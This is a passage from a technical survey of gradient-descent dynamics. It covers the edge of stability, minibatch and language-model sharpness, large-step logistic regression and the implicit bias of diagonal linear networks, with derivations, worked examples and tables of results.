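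In experiments, gradient flow on the modified loss, which adds the penalty (η/4)‖∇L‖², approximated gradient descent slightly more accurately than ordinary gradient flow did before the sharpness reached 2/η. But it failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises.

The experiments strongly support the central flow as a description of the average path. They are weaker evidence about why the sharpness stops rising, because Cohen, Damian and colleagues built the limit of 2/η into the flow. Their derivation of the flow is informal and covers only full-batch training.

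Rod Flow tracks the midpoint and half-difference of successive iterates, and the sharpness limit of 2/η, where η is the step size, follows from its equations. The midpoint moves along the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, plus a small correction. On a parabola with curvature λ, the squared half-difference grows at the rate η²λ²/2 − 2, which is positive exactly when λ exceeds 2/η. On the function x²/2 − x⁴/4, the squared half-difference settles at 1 − 2/η, which is the exact squared amplitude of the oscillation.

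Expanding Rod Flow around the midpoint and dropping its smaller terms gives the central flow's equation for the average position. Regis and Chewi compared both flows with gradient descent on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer. Both flows were orders of magnitude closer to gradient descent than gradient flow was. Rod Flow did better than the central flow on the convolutional network and somewhat worse on the other two.

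All the flows start only after the first violent oscillations have settled, so the comparison does not cover the onset of the edge of stability. During that phase the gradient can spike, and no smooth path can follow the resulting jumps.

### Why minibatches keep the sharpness lower

Cohen and colleagues found that under SGD, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, and that smaller minibatches lead to lower sharpness. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that a different quantity, batch sharpness, does level off at 2/η. Batch sharpness is the expected curvature of a minibatch loss along that minibatch's own gradient.

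The threshold is again 2/η because of what one step does to the loss on the minibatch that produced it. Let g be the minibatch gradient and H the Hessian of the same minibatch's loss. The step −ηg changes that loss by about −η‖g‖² + (η²/2)gᵀHg. Averaged over minibatches, the change is positive when

E[gᵀHg]/E[‖g‖²] > 2/η.

The left side is the batch sharpness, with each minibatch weighted by its squared gradient norm.

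Suppose the product model is trained on two examples, with inputs 0 and √2, and SGD draws one at each step. Only the second example can have a non-zero gradient, and near the zero-loss curve its loss has twice the curvature of the average loss. The batch sharpness is therefore twice the full-batch sharpness, so it reaches 2/η when the full-batch sharpness is 1/η. This 1/η limit on the full-batch sharpness matches the earlier limit for mean-square stability, but the two can differ for other inputs.

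Andreyev and Beneventano prove that, in the local quadratic model of the loss, SGD becomes unstable when the batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a term of order η, even if the full-batch sharpness is below 2/η. In their experiments, instability began when the batch sharpness reached 2/η.

This does not tell us where the full-batch sharpness ends up. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, calculated that by adding minibatch noise to the self-stabilisation equations. If ζ is the noise in the gradient along u, with mean zero and variance σ², then

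x → −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ.

In a steady state, the mean of x² is the same before and after a step. Treating x² and y as uncorrelated, this means

E[x²] = (1 + ηy)²E[x²] + η²σ².

The equation for y still requires E[x²] = 2a/b, so noise does not widen the oscillation on average. But noise adds to x² at every step, so the factor (1 + ηy)² has to be below 1 to compensate, and y must be negative. Replacing (1 + ηy)² by 1 + 2ηy and solving gives

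y = −ηbσ²/(4a).

The full-batch sharpness therefore settles ηbσ²/(4a) below 2/η. The noise variance σ² is roughly proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size, so this gap is too. The gap is also wider when progressive sharpening is weaker.

Liao and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, mostly at η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200. A fully connected network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 with full-batch gradient descent, 207.4 with minibatches of 1,000 and 190.8 with minibatches of 50. For a convolutional network, minibatches of 50 lowered the sharpness much more, from about 202 to about 131.

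In the fully connected network, the gap scaled as B^(−1.27) rather than the predicted B^(−1). The measured noise variance scaled as B^(−1.21), so most of the deviation comes from the noise and not from the formula's link between noise and gap. Some of the deviation is expected, because drawing minibatches without replacement from 5,000 images gives the noise variance an average exponent of about −1.07 between batch sizes of 50 and 1,000.

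The predicted size of the gap is sensitive to the measurement of a, so Liao and colleagues rescaled bσ² to match the gap at B = 50 before comparing it with the gaps at other batch sizes. These results therefore test the gap's relative size across batch sizes, not its absolute size.

The convolutional network is also outside the range where the formula is valid. A gap of 71 means that ηy is about −0.7, which makes 1 + 2ηy negative, even though it approximates a square, which can't be negative. Without this approximation, the steady-state equation gives a gap of 71 at a noise level where the formula gives only about 46.

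The derivation also assumes that a, b and σ² stay constant while the run reaches its steady state. Liao and colleagues' theorem linking the equations to SGD holds for only about as many steps as the theorem for full-batch gradient descent.

### Language models

Most language models train on minibatches with variants of Adam. Cai, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) proposed a definition of the edge of stability for this setting in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* At a saved checkpoint, they replace each minibatch loss with its second-order expansion and freeze the optimiser's scaling of the gradient components. The critical step size is the largest one at which the mean squared displacement stays bounded in the directions of positive curvature. Training is at the edge when its step size is close to this value.

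For full-batch gradient descent, the critical step size is 2 divided by the sharpness, so the definition reduces to the original one. Batch sharpness computed on the full batch instead measures curvature along the gradient, which can be well below the sharpness.

The definition leaves out negative curvature because it causes a separate instability. Along a direction with curvature −μ, each step on the quadratic model multiplies the average displacement by 1 + ημ. The model therefore diverges at every step size, and a smaller step only delays the divergence. But actual training remained stable.

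Cai and colleagues call this situation the edge of convexity when the negative curvature is small compared with the largest positive curvature. They observed it throughout their language-model runs. After the warm-up phase, in which the step size increases from a low value, the ratio of the two curvatures was at most about 0.1.

To find the critical step size, they added a penalty that cancels the most negative curvature, then simulated training on the quadratic model at a range of step sizes. They did this at over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, using GPT-style models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At many checkpoints, the simulations began to diverge at a step size close to the one used in training. In one example, the simulations were stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training step size and diverged at 1.2 times.

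Training left the edge of stability when the step size fell far enough. After some reductions, the critical step size later fell to the new training step size and training returned to the edge, much as in Cohen and colleagues' full-batch experiment. After larger reductions, training did not return to the edge before the run ended.

The edge also disappeared at small batch sizes. Below a certain batch size, the simulations stayed bounded at every step size tested, except early in training. Across five data sets, this threshold tended to be higher for those on which larger batches could still reach a near-optimal final loss.

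Training can continue when the step size exceeds the critical value. It did so in runs with a peak step size of 0.04, where the critical value averaged only about a tenth of the step size in use. But step sizes this far above the best range gave a higher final loss.

In July, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) had reached a different conclusion about small batches in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a transformer with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024. In their local simulations, they varied the step size and the batch size. At batch sizes of 1 and 64, stability depended mainly on the ratio of step size to batch size (η/B), so minibatch noise caused the instability. At 1,024, it depended on the step size alone, as in full-batch training. They conclude that most of training happens within a factor of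 two of an edge at every batch size.

Meterez and colleagues objected that earlier simulations by Cai and colleagues ran for at most 50 steps, which at small batch sizes covers too few tokens for some instabilities to appear. The October study also uses a fixed number of steps, so the objection may still apply. But the July result depends on removing the 1% of sequences with the largest estimated curvature, because otherwise a single outlier made almost every simulation diverge.

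In some of their simulations, the quadratic model was stable at a given step size and batch size but diverged when they halved both. Mean-square stability rules this out, but the Lyapunov criterion for typical runs allows it. They take this as a sign that SGD training sometimes occurs where typical runs are stable but the mean square is not.

The two studies also report different amounts of negative curvature. After applying Adam's scaling, Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. They suspect this comes from units that are almost never active, because Adam's average of their squared gradients shrinks nearly to zero and the scaling then magnifies their curvature. The ratio of 0.1 may therefore depend on the model and the optimiser settings.

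Meterez and colleagues also tested how long a quadratic model can predict training. After each tenth of the run, they replaced the loss with a quadratic whose curvature matrix leaves out negative curvature, and trained on it for another 10% of the total tokens. The table gives the share of the full training budget over which the quadratic predicted the decrease in loss to within 10%.

| Starting checkpoint | Batch size 1 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 1,024 |
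|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| 70% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 8.4% | 10.0% |

The quadratic model was accurate only late in training, after the step size had decayed. When Meterez and colleagues kept the step size constant and averaged the parameters, the model matched training very poorly, which they suspect is related to the edge of stability. That would fit the October finding that training leaves the edge as the step size decays. At the edge, oscillation keeps changing the curvature, which is fixed in a quadratic model. In the runs with a decaying step size, the curvature began to grow again once training had left the edge.

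## What happens when zero loss is reached only at infinity?

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy on labels that give each class a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The loss can then approach zero only as the weights grow without bound.

### Separable data and the margin

Take N examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ = ±1, and a linear classifier with weight vector w. Call zᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ) the score of example i, which is positive when the classifier gets the example right. The logistic loss is

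L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−zᵢ)).

The data are linearly separable if some w makes every score positive. Scaling up such a w raises every score, and the loss tends to zero. The zero-loss set is still empty, because every term of the loss is positive at any finite score.

The margin γ is the largest possible value of the smallest score when w has length 1. The unit vector that attains it is the max-margin direction, which puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. The examples whose score equals γ in this direction are the support vectors. From here on, all inputs have length at most 1, as in most of the theory.

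### Why every fixed step size becomes stable

For a single example, the slope of the loss with respect to the score has size p = 1/(1 + e^z). If ℓ is the loss on that example, p equals 1 − e^(−ℓ), which is never more than ℓ. The second derivative is p(1 − p), which is smaller still. Averaging over the examples gives

‖∇L‖ ≤ L and sharpness ≤ L.

*Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (Kale, Marion and colleagues, 2026) combines these bounds with two that hold everywhere: the gradient is at most 1 and the sharpness is at most 1/4.

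As the loss goes to zero, the sharpness eventually falls below 2/η for any fixed step size η. By contrast, the sharpness at a finite minimum is a fixed positive value, so a step size too large for stability there stays too large. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, prove that once the loss is at most 1/η, it never rises again. The next step then has length at most 1, which is too short for the curvature to change much along it.

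This leaves open whether gradient descent with a large step size ever gets the loss that low.

### The tail fixes the direction

When all the scores are large, example i, with score zᵢ, contributes a gradient of size about e^(−zᵢ). As w grows longer, the examples with the smallest scores dominate the gradient exponentially, so each update is almost entirely a combination of those examples. The direction of w stops changing only when it is a positive combination of examples that share the smallest score, which is the condition that identifies the max-margin direction. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proved that the direction of w converges to the max-margin direction when the step size is small.

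Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction for every constant step size η. After t steps, the component of w along that direction is at least log(t)/γ plus a constant, while the perpendicular component stays bounded, so the angle between w and the max-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t. The limit of the perpendicular component does not depend on η. The proof assumes that the support vectors span the data, and its constants grow exponentially with η.

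In an example from the same paper, the exponential loss, e^(−z), behaves very differently. The data are two points with label +1, at (γ, 1) and (γ, −1). If w = (a, v), where a is the max-margin component, the total loss is e^(−γa)(e^v + e^(−v)). Wu, Braverman and Lee prove that if η ≥ 4, γ < 1/4, and initially a is between 0 and 2 and |v| ≥ 1, the loss goes to infinity while v changes sign at every step.

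Suppose gradient descent on the exponential loss starts at a = 0 and v = 1, with γ = 0.2 and η = 4. The first step takes v to −8.4 and raises the loss from 3.1 to about 2,700. The second takes v to almost 10,900, and the loss then has about 4,500 digits. With the total logistic loss, the first step from the same point moves v only to −0.85, because each example's slope is at most 1.

The logistic and exponential losses are nearly identical at large positive scores, so gradient descent with small steps converges to the same direction on both. At large negative scores, the logistic loss grows linearly and the exponential loss grows exponentially. This growth rate determines whether large steps make gradient descent diverge.

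Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, confirm this by dividing the step size by the current loss. For the exponential loss, this amounts to running gradient descent on log L, whose gradient is bounded. With this change, large steps work for the exponential loss too.

### An unstable phase, then a monotone one

With a large step size, the loss first jumps up and down and then falls steadily. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues bound how long the unstable phase lasts. Each step moves w along the max-margin direction by at least ηγ times the average of the slopes p. While the loss is above 1/η, that average is at least of order 1/η, so each step makes progress of at least order γ. But the length of w stays below about η/γ, up to logarithms, so the phase can last only about η/γ² steps when η is large.

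Once the loss is small, the gradient is at least about γL. A step lowers the loss by about η‖∇L‖², so 1/L rises by at least about ηγ² per step. After t more steps,

L ≲ 1/(ηγ²t),

up to logarithmic factors. A larger step size makes this phase faster but may prolong the first one. For a budget of T steps, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues balance the two by taking η proportional to T, which gives a final loss of order 1/T², again up to logarithms. They also construct a data set on which any constant step size that never lets the loss rise leaves it at least of order 1/T.

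A small example shows the phases and how loose the bound can be. Take the inputs (0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, −0.4), both with label +1. The max-margin direction is (1, 0) and the margin is 0.2. Iterating gradient descent from w = 0 gives these losses:

| Step | η = 4 | η = 1,000 | η = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.609 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 0.567 | 13.8 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
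| 4 | 0.510 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

At step size η = 1,000, the unstable phase lasts four steps, while the upper bound from Wu, Bartlett and colleagues is 1.5 million. At η = 4, the loss L never rises, but 1/L grows by only about 0.16 per step, so the loss takes roughly 275,000 steps to reach 2.3 × 10⁻⁵.

### How long can the unstable phase last?

In the two large-step runs, the scores at each step are proportional to η. Every score after the start is far from zero, so each slope is almost exactly 0 or 1, and gradient descent adds the misclassified examples to w and ignores the rest. This is a batch version of the perceptron, a classic algorithm for finding a separating boundary. *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm* (2024) proves that gradient descent, with its weights divided by η, approaches this algorithm as η goes to infinity. After four steps the smaller score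 is 0.01η and the loss is about e^(−0.01η)/2, so raising η lowers the loss without adding steps.

In *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, Musat and Boumal (2026) prove that this happens for every separable data set, with any number of classes. The perceptron finishes within about 4N/γ² steps, and gradient descent follows it closely if η is large enough. The required η depends on the smallest gap between the best and next-best class scores along the perceptron's path.

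*Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) shows that in two dimensions, the margin γ and the number of examples are enough to determine a sufficient η. The low-loss region widens in proportion to the distance along the max-margin direction. Gradient descent can keep missing this region only by jumping across it, and each jump multiplies the weights' component in that direction by at least 1 + γ². That component is at least ηγ/2 after the first step and can never exceed about η/γ, so the number of jumps is bounded independently of η.

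Crawshaw and Liu conjectured the same for higher dimensions, but Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, disproved it. For N examples in d dimensions and a small enough margin, the longest possible unstable phase grows like

(log η)^(min(N, d) − 2).

An example with a negligible gradient can become important again later, and with three or more examples in three or more dimensions this can happen repeatedly. The result is compatible with Musat and Boumal's because the worst data set may change with η, whereas they fix the data set before raising η. Both results make the earlier bound, which is proportional to η, look very pessimistic. Crawshaw and Liu likewise found that the unstable phase did not get longer as they raised the step size exponentially on 256 MNIST digits.

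### Is instability needed for speed?

Zhang and colleagues compare how many steps different choices of step size need to reach a loss of ε. "Scaled" means the step size is roughly η divided by the current loss.

| Step size | Steps to reach loss ε, up to constants and, in the first two rows, logarithms |
|---|---|
| Small, constant | 1/(γ²ε) |
| Large, constant | 1/(γ²√ε) |
| Small, scaled | log(1/ε)/γ² |
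| Large, scaled | 1/γ² |

The last row is their own result, for the average of the iterates. After 1/γ² steps, the loss at this average is at most e^(−γ²η/4), so increasing η can bring the loss below any target without more steps. They prove that, up to a constant factor, no method using only batch gradients can even separate every data set of margin γ in fewer steps. They also give an example in which scaled steps need at least on the order of log(1/ε) iterations if the loss never rises.

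Gradient descent can achieve most of the gain over small constant steps while remaining stable. Kale and colleagues fix a growing sequence of step sizes in advance, using only γ and the starting point. Each step size η is small enough to keep the loss below 1/η, so the loss never rises. Solving their recursion shows that the step sizes eventually grow like exp((1.5γ²t)^(1/3)), up to smaller factors. This is faster than any power of t but slower than a true exponential, although they call the convergence exponential.

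### The direction after finitely many steps

The larger step size also has a drawback in the small example, because it leaves the weights farther from the max-margin direction at the same loss. At η = 1,000, the weights after four steps are (400, 175), which is 23.6 degrees from that direction. The run at η = 4 reaches the same loss at about (53, 0.6), less than one degree away.

Further training hardly helps, because only the second example still has a noticeable gradient, and its score grows logarithmically. After a million more steps the angle is still 21.2 degrees, and bringing the two scores level would take about 10⁴⁰ steps. The theorem that every constant step size leads to the max-margin direction is true for this run, but it doesn't help predict the direction after any practical number of steps. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues note a related limitation. When η grows with the number of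 steps, the weight vector can become so long that the researchers cannot prove a good margin.

Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, explain such finite-time effects by extending the account of oscillation across a zero-loss set to losses without one. They use the max-margin line in place of the set. Their simplest model is the loss e^(−x)y², for which gradient descent gives

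x → x + ηe^(−x)y²,

y → (1 − 2ηe^(−x))y.

The oscillation in y pushes x past log η, where the curvature 2e^(−x) drops below 2/η. This is self-stabilisation, as in neural networks, but without progressive sharpening to oppose it. In logistic regression, the loss itself also pushes w along the valley, which keeps getting flatter.

That flattening can preserve part of the oscillation. Along the max-margin line, w grows like log(t)/γ. If the only examples that constrain some perpendicular direction have a larger score m > γ along this line, the curvature in that direction falls like t^(−m/γ). Its sum over all steps is finite, so the total contraction is too, and a residue from the unstable phase remains. When the support vectors constrain the direction, the curvature falls like 1/t, so the sum diverges, and in Tarmoun and colleagues' symmetric data the residue vanishes.

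In one experiment with an unconstrained direction, larger step sizes left a larger residue and a larger angle to the max-margin line. On other data, the residue fell as η increased or changed non-monotonically. The proofs cover data sets that are symmetric about the max-margin line and a limited range of large step sizes.

The product model in our running example loses its dependence on the step size in a different way. With the loss log(1 + e^(−xy)), small steps barely change the imbalance x² − y², as before. But xy now grows without bound, so the ratio of the weights tends to 1 even under gradient flow, which keeps the imbalance fixed. For example, gradient flow from (2, 0.25) reaches a loss of 10⁻⁶ at about (3.99, 3.46).

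### Minibatches

For SGD, the bound on each example's gradient by its own loss matters a second time, because it makes the minibatch noise fade along with the curvature. Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-Entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability*, use this to analyse classification with K classes at any constant step size. For minibatches of size B, the lowest expected loss in the first t steps is at most

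[K − 1 + log²(γ²ηt) + η²(1 + 1/B)²]/(γ²ηt).

They define a stable region of low loss in which the expected loss falls at each step. Unlike full-batch gradient descent, SGD can leave this region after an unlucky minibatch. They prove that SGD returns within a bounded number of steps with high probability, and that exits become rarer as the loss falls.

The bound guarantees convergence but does not show that very large steps make it faster. Once η² dominates the numerator, the bound is proportional to η/t, so it gets worse as η grows. Kale and colleagues obtain much faster convergence for SGD by adapting each step size to the current minibatch loss.

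### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each input by the worst nearby one, so that small changes to the input cannot easily fool the classifier. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to c, the loss on an example becomes

log(1 + exp(−zᵢ + c Σⱼ|wⱼ|)).

Feng and Paudice (2026) prove in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that if the data remain separable under attack, every constant step size η leads to the same direction, the max-margin direction of the perturbed data. This direction generally differs from the ordinary max-margin direction.

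However, the loss is no longer guaranteed to eventually decrease monotonically. It has a kink wherever a weight is zero, so low loss no longer implies low curvature, and weights that should be zero can keep jumping across the kink. For any number of steps T above 64/c, with c < 2, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which the loss after T steps exceeds a fixed positive constant at every step size. On the same data, the loss rises infinitely often.

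In a product model, the step size η affects the adversarial solution. Feng and Paudice apply the Huber loss to (x + δ)y, where the attacker picks δ between −c and c. Without the attack, gradient descent that starts somewhat above the stability threshold ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. With the attack and a small enough η, the final sharpness is at most of order η + c². Under attack, every point with y = 0 is a minimum, and the attack drives x towards zero along this line. Feng and Paudice also trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. Under attack, the sharpness again rose at first and then drifted down instead of staying near 2/η.

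### Data that no line separates

If the data are not separable and the inputs span the space, the logistic loss has a single finite minimum, with sharpness λ, and the stability threshold applies again. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) reports runs on real data sets in which period-two oscillation began at η = 2/λ, followed by longer cycles and then chaos.

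In one of the paper's examples, the threshold rises as the data get closer to being separable. All n data points have the same label; n − 1 of them share the same unit-length input, and the other has the negative of that input. Then λ = (n − 1)/n², so the threshold is 8 for n = 2 and about 22 for n = 10. It grows roughly like 2n as the one conflicting point becomes a smaller part of the data.

A step size η below 2/λ guarantees convergence only from nearby starting points. In one dimension, Meng, Orvieto and colleagues prove convergence from every starting point for η up to 1/λ, but for any value of ηλ between 1 and 2 they construct data on which some runs end in a cycle. In higher dimensions, such data exist however small ηλ is. The constructions add a few very large inputs that affect the gradient only in certain regions and push the iterates back into the cycle.

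Meng, Goujaud and colleagues (2025) therefore asked in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* whether giving all the inputs the same length would rule out cycles. In one dimension it does, for step sizes up to 2/λ. In higher dimensions cycles remain possible at every ratio, although the data sets that produce them are extremely lopsided. If the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere, gradient descent on the expected loss converges from every starting point whenever η is below 2/λ.

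## Which solution does a finite step size select in sparse regression?

Linear regression with more features than examples has infinitely many zero-loss solutions, all with finite weights. If each weight is a product of two parameters, we can describe exactly which solution training reaches with a finite step size.

Take N examples with inputs xᵢ, each made up of d > N features, and targets yᵢ. A linear model with weight vector β predicts β·xᵢ, and its loss is

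L(β) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (β·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

In sparse regression, only a few of the true weights are non-zero, and the task is to find them when there are too few examples to determine β from the data alone. A standard approach is to choose the β with the smallest sum of absolute weights, Σⱼ|βⱼ|, among those that fit the data. With Gaussian inputs and s non-zero true weights, this recovers the true β once N is of order s log d.

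A diagonal linear network sets βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ and trains the vectors u and v. It consists of d copies of the product model that share one loss. Its predictions are still linear in the inputs, but training u and v leads to different solutions from training β directly.

### What gradient flow selects

Write gⱼ for the derivative of L with respect to βⱼ. Gradient flow obeys duⱼ/dt = −gⱼvⱼ and dvⱼ/dt = −gⱼuⱼ, so uⱼ + vⱼ grows at the rate −gⱼ and uⱼ − vⱼ at the rate gⱼ. Suppose every uⱼ starts at √2·α and every vⱼ at 0, where α now stands for the scale of the initialisation. Then β starts at zero, and since 4uⱼvⱼ = (uⱼ + vⱼ)² − (uⱼ − vⱼ)²,

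βⱼ = α² sinh(−2∫gⱼ dt).

The gradient with respect to β is always a weighted sum of the inputs xᵢ, and so is its integral. At the end of training, the vector with entries arcsinh(βⱼ/α²) is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs too. Exactly one zero-loss solution has this property, namely the one that minimises

ψ(β) = ½ Σⱼ [βⱼ arcsinh(βⱼ/α²) − √(βⱼ² + α⁴) + α²],

because the derivative of ψ with respect to βⱼ is ½ arcsinh(βⱼ/α²). Woodworth and colleagues proved this in 2020.

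For large α, ψ is close to Σⱼβⱼ²/(4α²), so gradient flow picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares. For small α, ψ is close to ln(1/α)·Σⱼ|βⱼ|, so gradient flow picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Starting small favours solutions with few nonzero weights because the weights then grow exponentially. The weight of a feature with a somewhat larger gradient becomes much larger than the others and fits the data before they have grown much.

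For example, suppose the only training input is (1, 2) and its target is 2. Of the weights β that fit this exactly, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest sum of squares and (0, 1) has the smallest sum of absolute values. Gradient flow reaches (0.379, 0.811) from α = 1, (0.069, 0.965) from α = 0.1 and (0.007, 0.996) from α = 0.01.

The starting scale can also differ between features. If feature j starts at αⱼ and all the αⱼ are small, gradient flow approximately minimises Σⱼ ln(1/αⱼ)|βⱼ|. Features that start smaller have further to grow, so their weights carry a larger penalty. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) shows that deeper diagonal networks also minimise a modified sum of absolute weights as the initialisation shrinks to zero.

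### The effective initialisation

One step of gradient descent multiplies uⱼ + vⱼ by 1 − ηgⱼ and uⱼ − vⱼ by 1 + ηgⱼ. Their product, the imbalance uⱼ² − vⱼ², therefore changes by the factor 1 − η²gⱼ², as in the two-parameter model. It starts at 2α², so at the end its absolute value is 2αⱼ², where

αⱼ² = α² Πₖ |1 − η²gⱼ,ₖ²|

and gⱼ,ₖ is the gradient at step k. Repeating the calculation for gradient flow with these products gives

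arcsinh(βⱼ/αⱼ²) = −2η Σₖ gⱼ,ₖ + cⱼ,

cⱼ = Σₖ [2ηgⱼ,ₖ + ln|(1 − ηgⱼ,ₖ)/(1 + ηgⱼ,ₖ)|].

Apart from cⱼ, this is the condition for gradient flow started at αⱼ instead of α. Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, call αⱼ the effective initialisation. They proved that if the iterates converge to a zero-loss solution, it is the one that minimises

ψ(β) − ψ(b) − ∇ψ(b)·(β − b),

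with αⱼ in place of α in ψ, and with the shifted starting point bⱼ = αⱼ² sinh(cⱼ). This expression is the Bregman divergence from b, the gap at β between ψ and its tangent at b. The result holds for almost every step size, and the step size may change during the run. It also covers SGD, with gⱼ,ₖ taken from the minibatch at step k, because minibatch gradients are weighted sums of inputs as well.

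Even and colleagues argue that the shift can roughly be ignored because, under their conditions for convergence, |bⱼ| is at most α², which is tiny compared with the weights of a solution. But b affects the result through bⱼ/αⱼ², and αⱼ² can be much smaller than α². For small steps, cⱼ is about −(2/3)Σₖ(ηgⱼ,ₖ)³, which is negligible next to the shrinkage, but cⱼ is not negligible for large steps.

In the two-feature example, gradient descent from α = 0.1 with η = 0.2, which is below the stability threshold at the solution, shrinks the imbalance to 52% of its initial value for the first feature and to 2.8% for the second. The table compares the result with what the formula gives under other assumptions.

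| Case | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.069 | 0.965 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.2 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| Effective initialisation without the shift | 0.208 | 0.896 |
| Same total shrinkage, split equally, without the shift | 0.024 | 0.988 |

Without the shift, the formula gives the correct direction of the change but a size about five times too large. The shifted starting point has b₂ = 0.0009, which is small compared with β₂ but more than three times α₂². The largest value of η|gⱼ| in this run is 0.8. This is well outside the range in which Even and colleagues prove convergence, but their description of the limit still applies.

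The last row shows that how the shrinkage is split between the two features matters as much as its total amount. Smaller effective initialisations would bring the solution closer to (0, 1) if they shrank equally for both features. In the actual run, the second feature has twice the gradient of the first, so its imbalance shrinks much more. This raises the penalty on the weight that the sparse solution needs.

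### How much the imbalances shrink

Even and colleagues call the logarithm of the shrinkage, Gⱼ = ln(α²/αⱼ²), the gain of feature j. When α is small, ψ is approximately

Σⱼ [ln(1/α) + Gⱼ/2]·|βⱼ|,

so equal gains act like a smaller α, and unequal gains change the relative costs of the weights.

For step sizes in their provable range, they bound the expected sum of the gains above and below by multiples of η² times the sum of the losses over all steps. With Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and minibatches of size B, this makes the total gain of order

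(ηd/B) · ln(1/α) · Σⱼ|βⱼ|,

where β is the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. At the same step size, the total gain for SGD with single examples is thus of order N times that for gradient descent. Since the total depends on the ratio η/B, doubling both leaves it about the same.

As in the two-parameter model, the imbalances shrink more if the loss falls slowly. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, had already found this for a continuous-time model of SGD with Brownian noise. As the step size approaches the largest value at which a run still converges, the iterates bounce for longer and the sum of the losses grows without limit. In the experiments of Even and colleagues, the gains of both algorithms became very large near that value.

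### Why gradient descent and SGD split the shrinkage differently

Gradient descent can get worse at finding sparse solutions while SGD gets better because the two methods differ in which features shrink. The total amount of shrinkage does not explain this.

At the start, β is zero and the prediction error on example i is −β\*·xᵢ, where β\* is the true weight vector. The full-batch gradient is therefore the average of −(β\*·xᵢ)xᵢ. If the features are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, its expected value is −β\*, so the gradient is large on the useful features (those with non-zero true weights) and close to zero on the others.

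The gradient on one example is different. Whenever β\*·xᵢ is large, it is large on every feature that happens to be large in xᵢ, useful or not. These contributions mostly cancel in the full-batch average, but squaring each one first prevents the cancellation. The expected squared gradient of feature j on one example is

Σₖ(βₖ\*)² + 2(βⱼ\*)².

Suppose there are 20 examples and three true weights equal to 1. Averaged over data sets, the squared full-batch gradient at the start is 1.2 on a useful feature and 0.15 on any other, a ratio of 8. The squared gradient for a single example averages 5 on a useful feature and 3 on any other.

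Gradient descent therefore shrinks the effective α mainly for the useful features, which penalizes their weights more. SGD shrinks it by similar amounts for all features, which is nearly the same as starting from a smaller α. This argument uses only the first gradient. Even and colleagues observed that the first few steps largely determine how the gains are distributed, but they did not prove it, and they regard an exact analysis of the whole trajectory as out of reach.

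Their main experiment used 20 examples, 30 Gaussian features, three non-zero true weights, no noise in the targets and α = 0.1. They ran gradient descent and SGD to convergence at a range of step sizes and measured the loss on test data. At small step sizes, both matched gradient flow. As the step size increased, the test loss fell for SGD and rose for gradient descent, with the largest changes just below the step size at which each algorithm stopped converging.

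To check the explanation, they fixed a weight vector with four non-zero entries and drew 100 data sets, each with 50 examples and 100 features. Gradient descent's gains were much higher on the four features with non-zero weights than on the other 96, and were roughly proportional to the squares of the true weights. SGD's gains were similar across all 100 features.

### Runs at the edge of stability

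In a third set-up, with 50 examples, 100 features and two non-zero weights, the sparse solution was too sharp for the step size. Gradient descent first followed gradient flow towards that solution, but could not settle there and began to oscillate.

Near the sparse solution, uⱼ and vⱼ are almost zero for every feature that is not useful. Their gradients are then almost zero too, so only the useful features can oscillate. The oscillation kept shrinking the useful features' imbalances, and their weights drifted towards zero until the sharpness was just below 2/η. Other features had to make up for the lost weight, so gradient descent ended away from the sparse solution.

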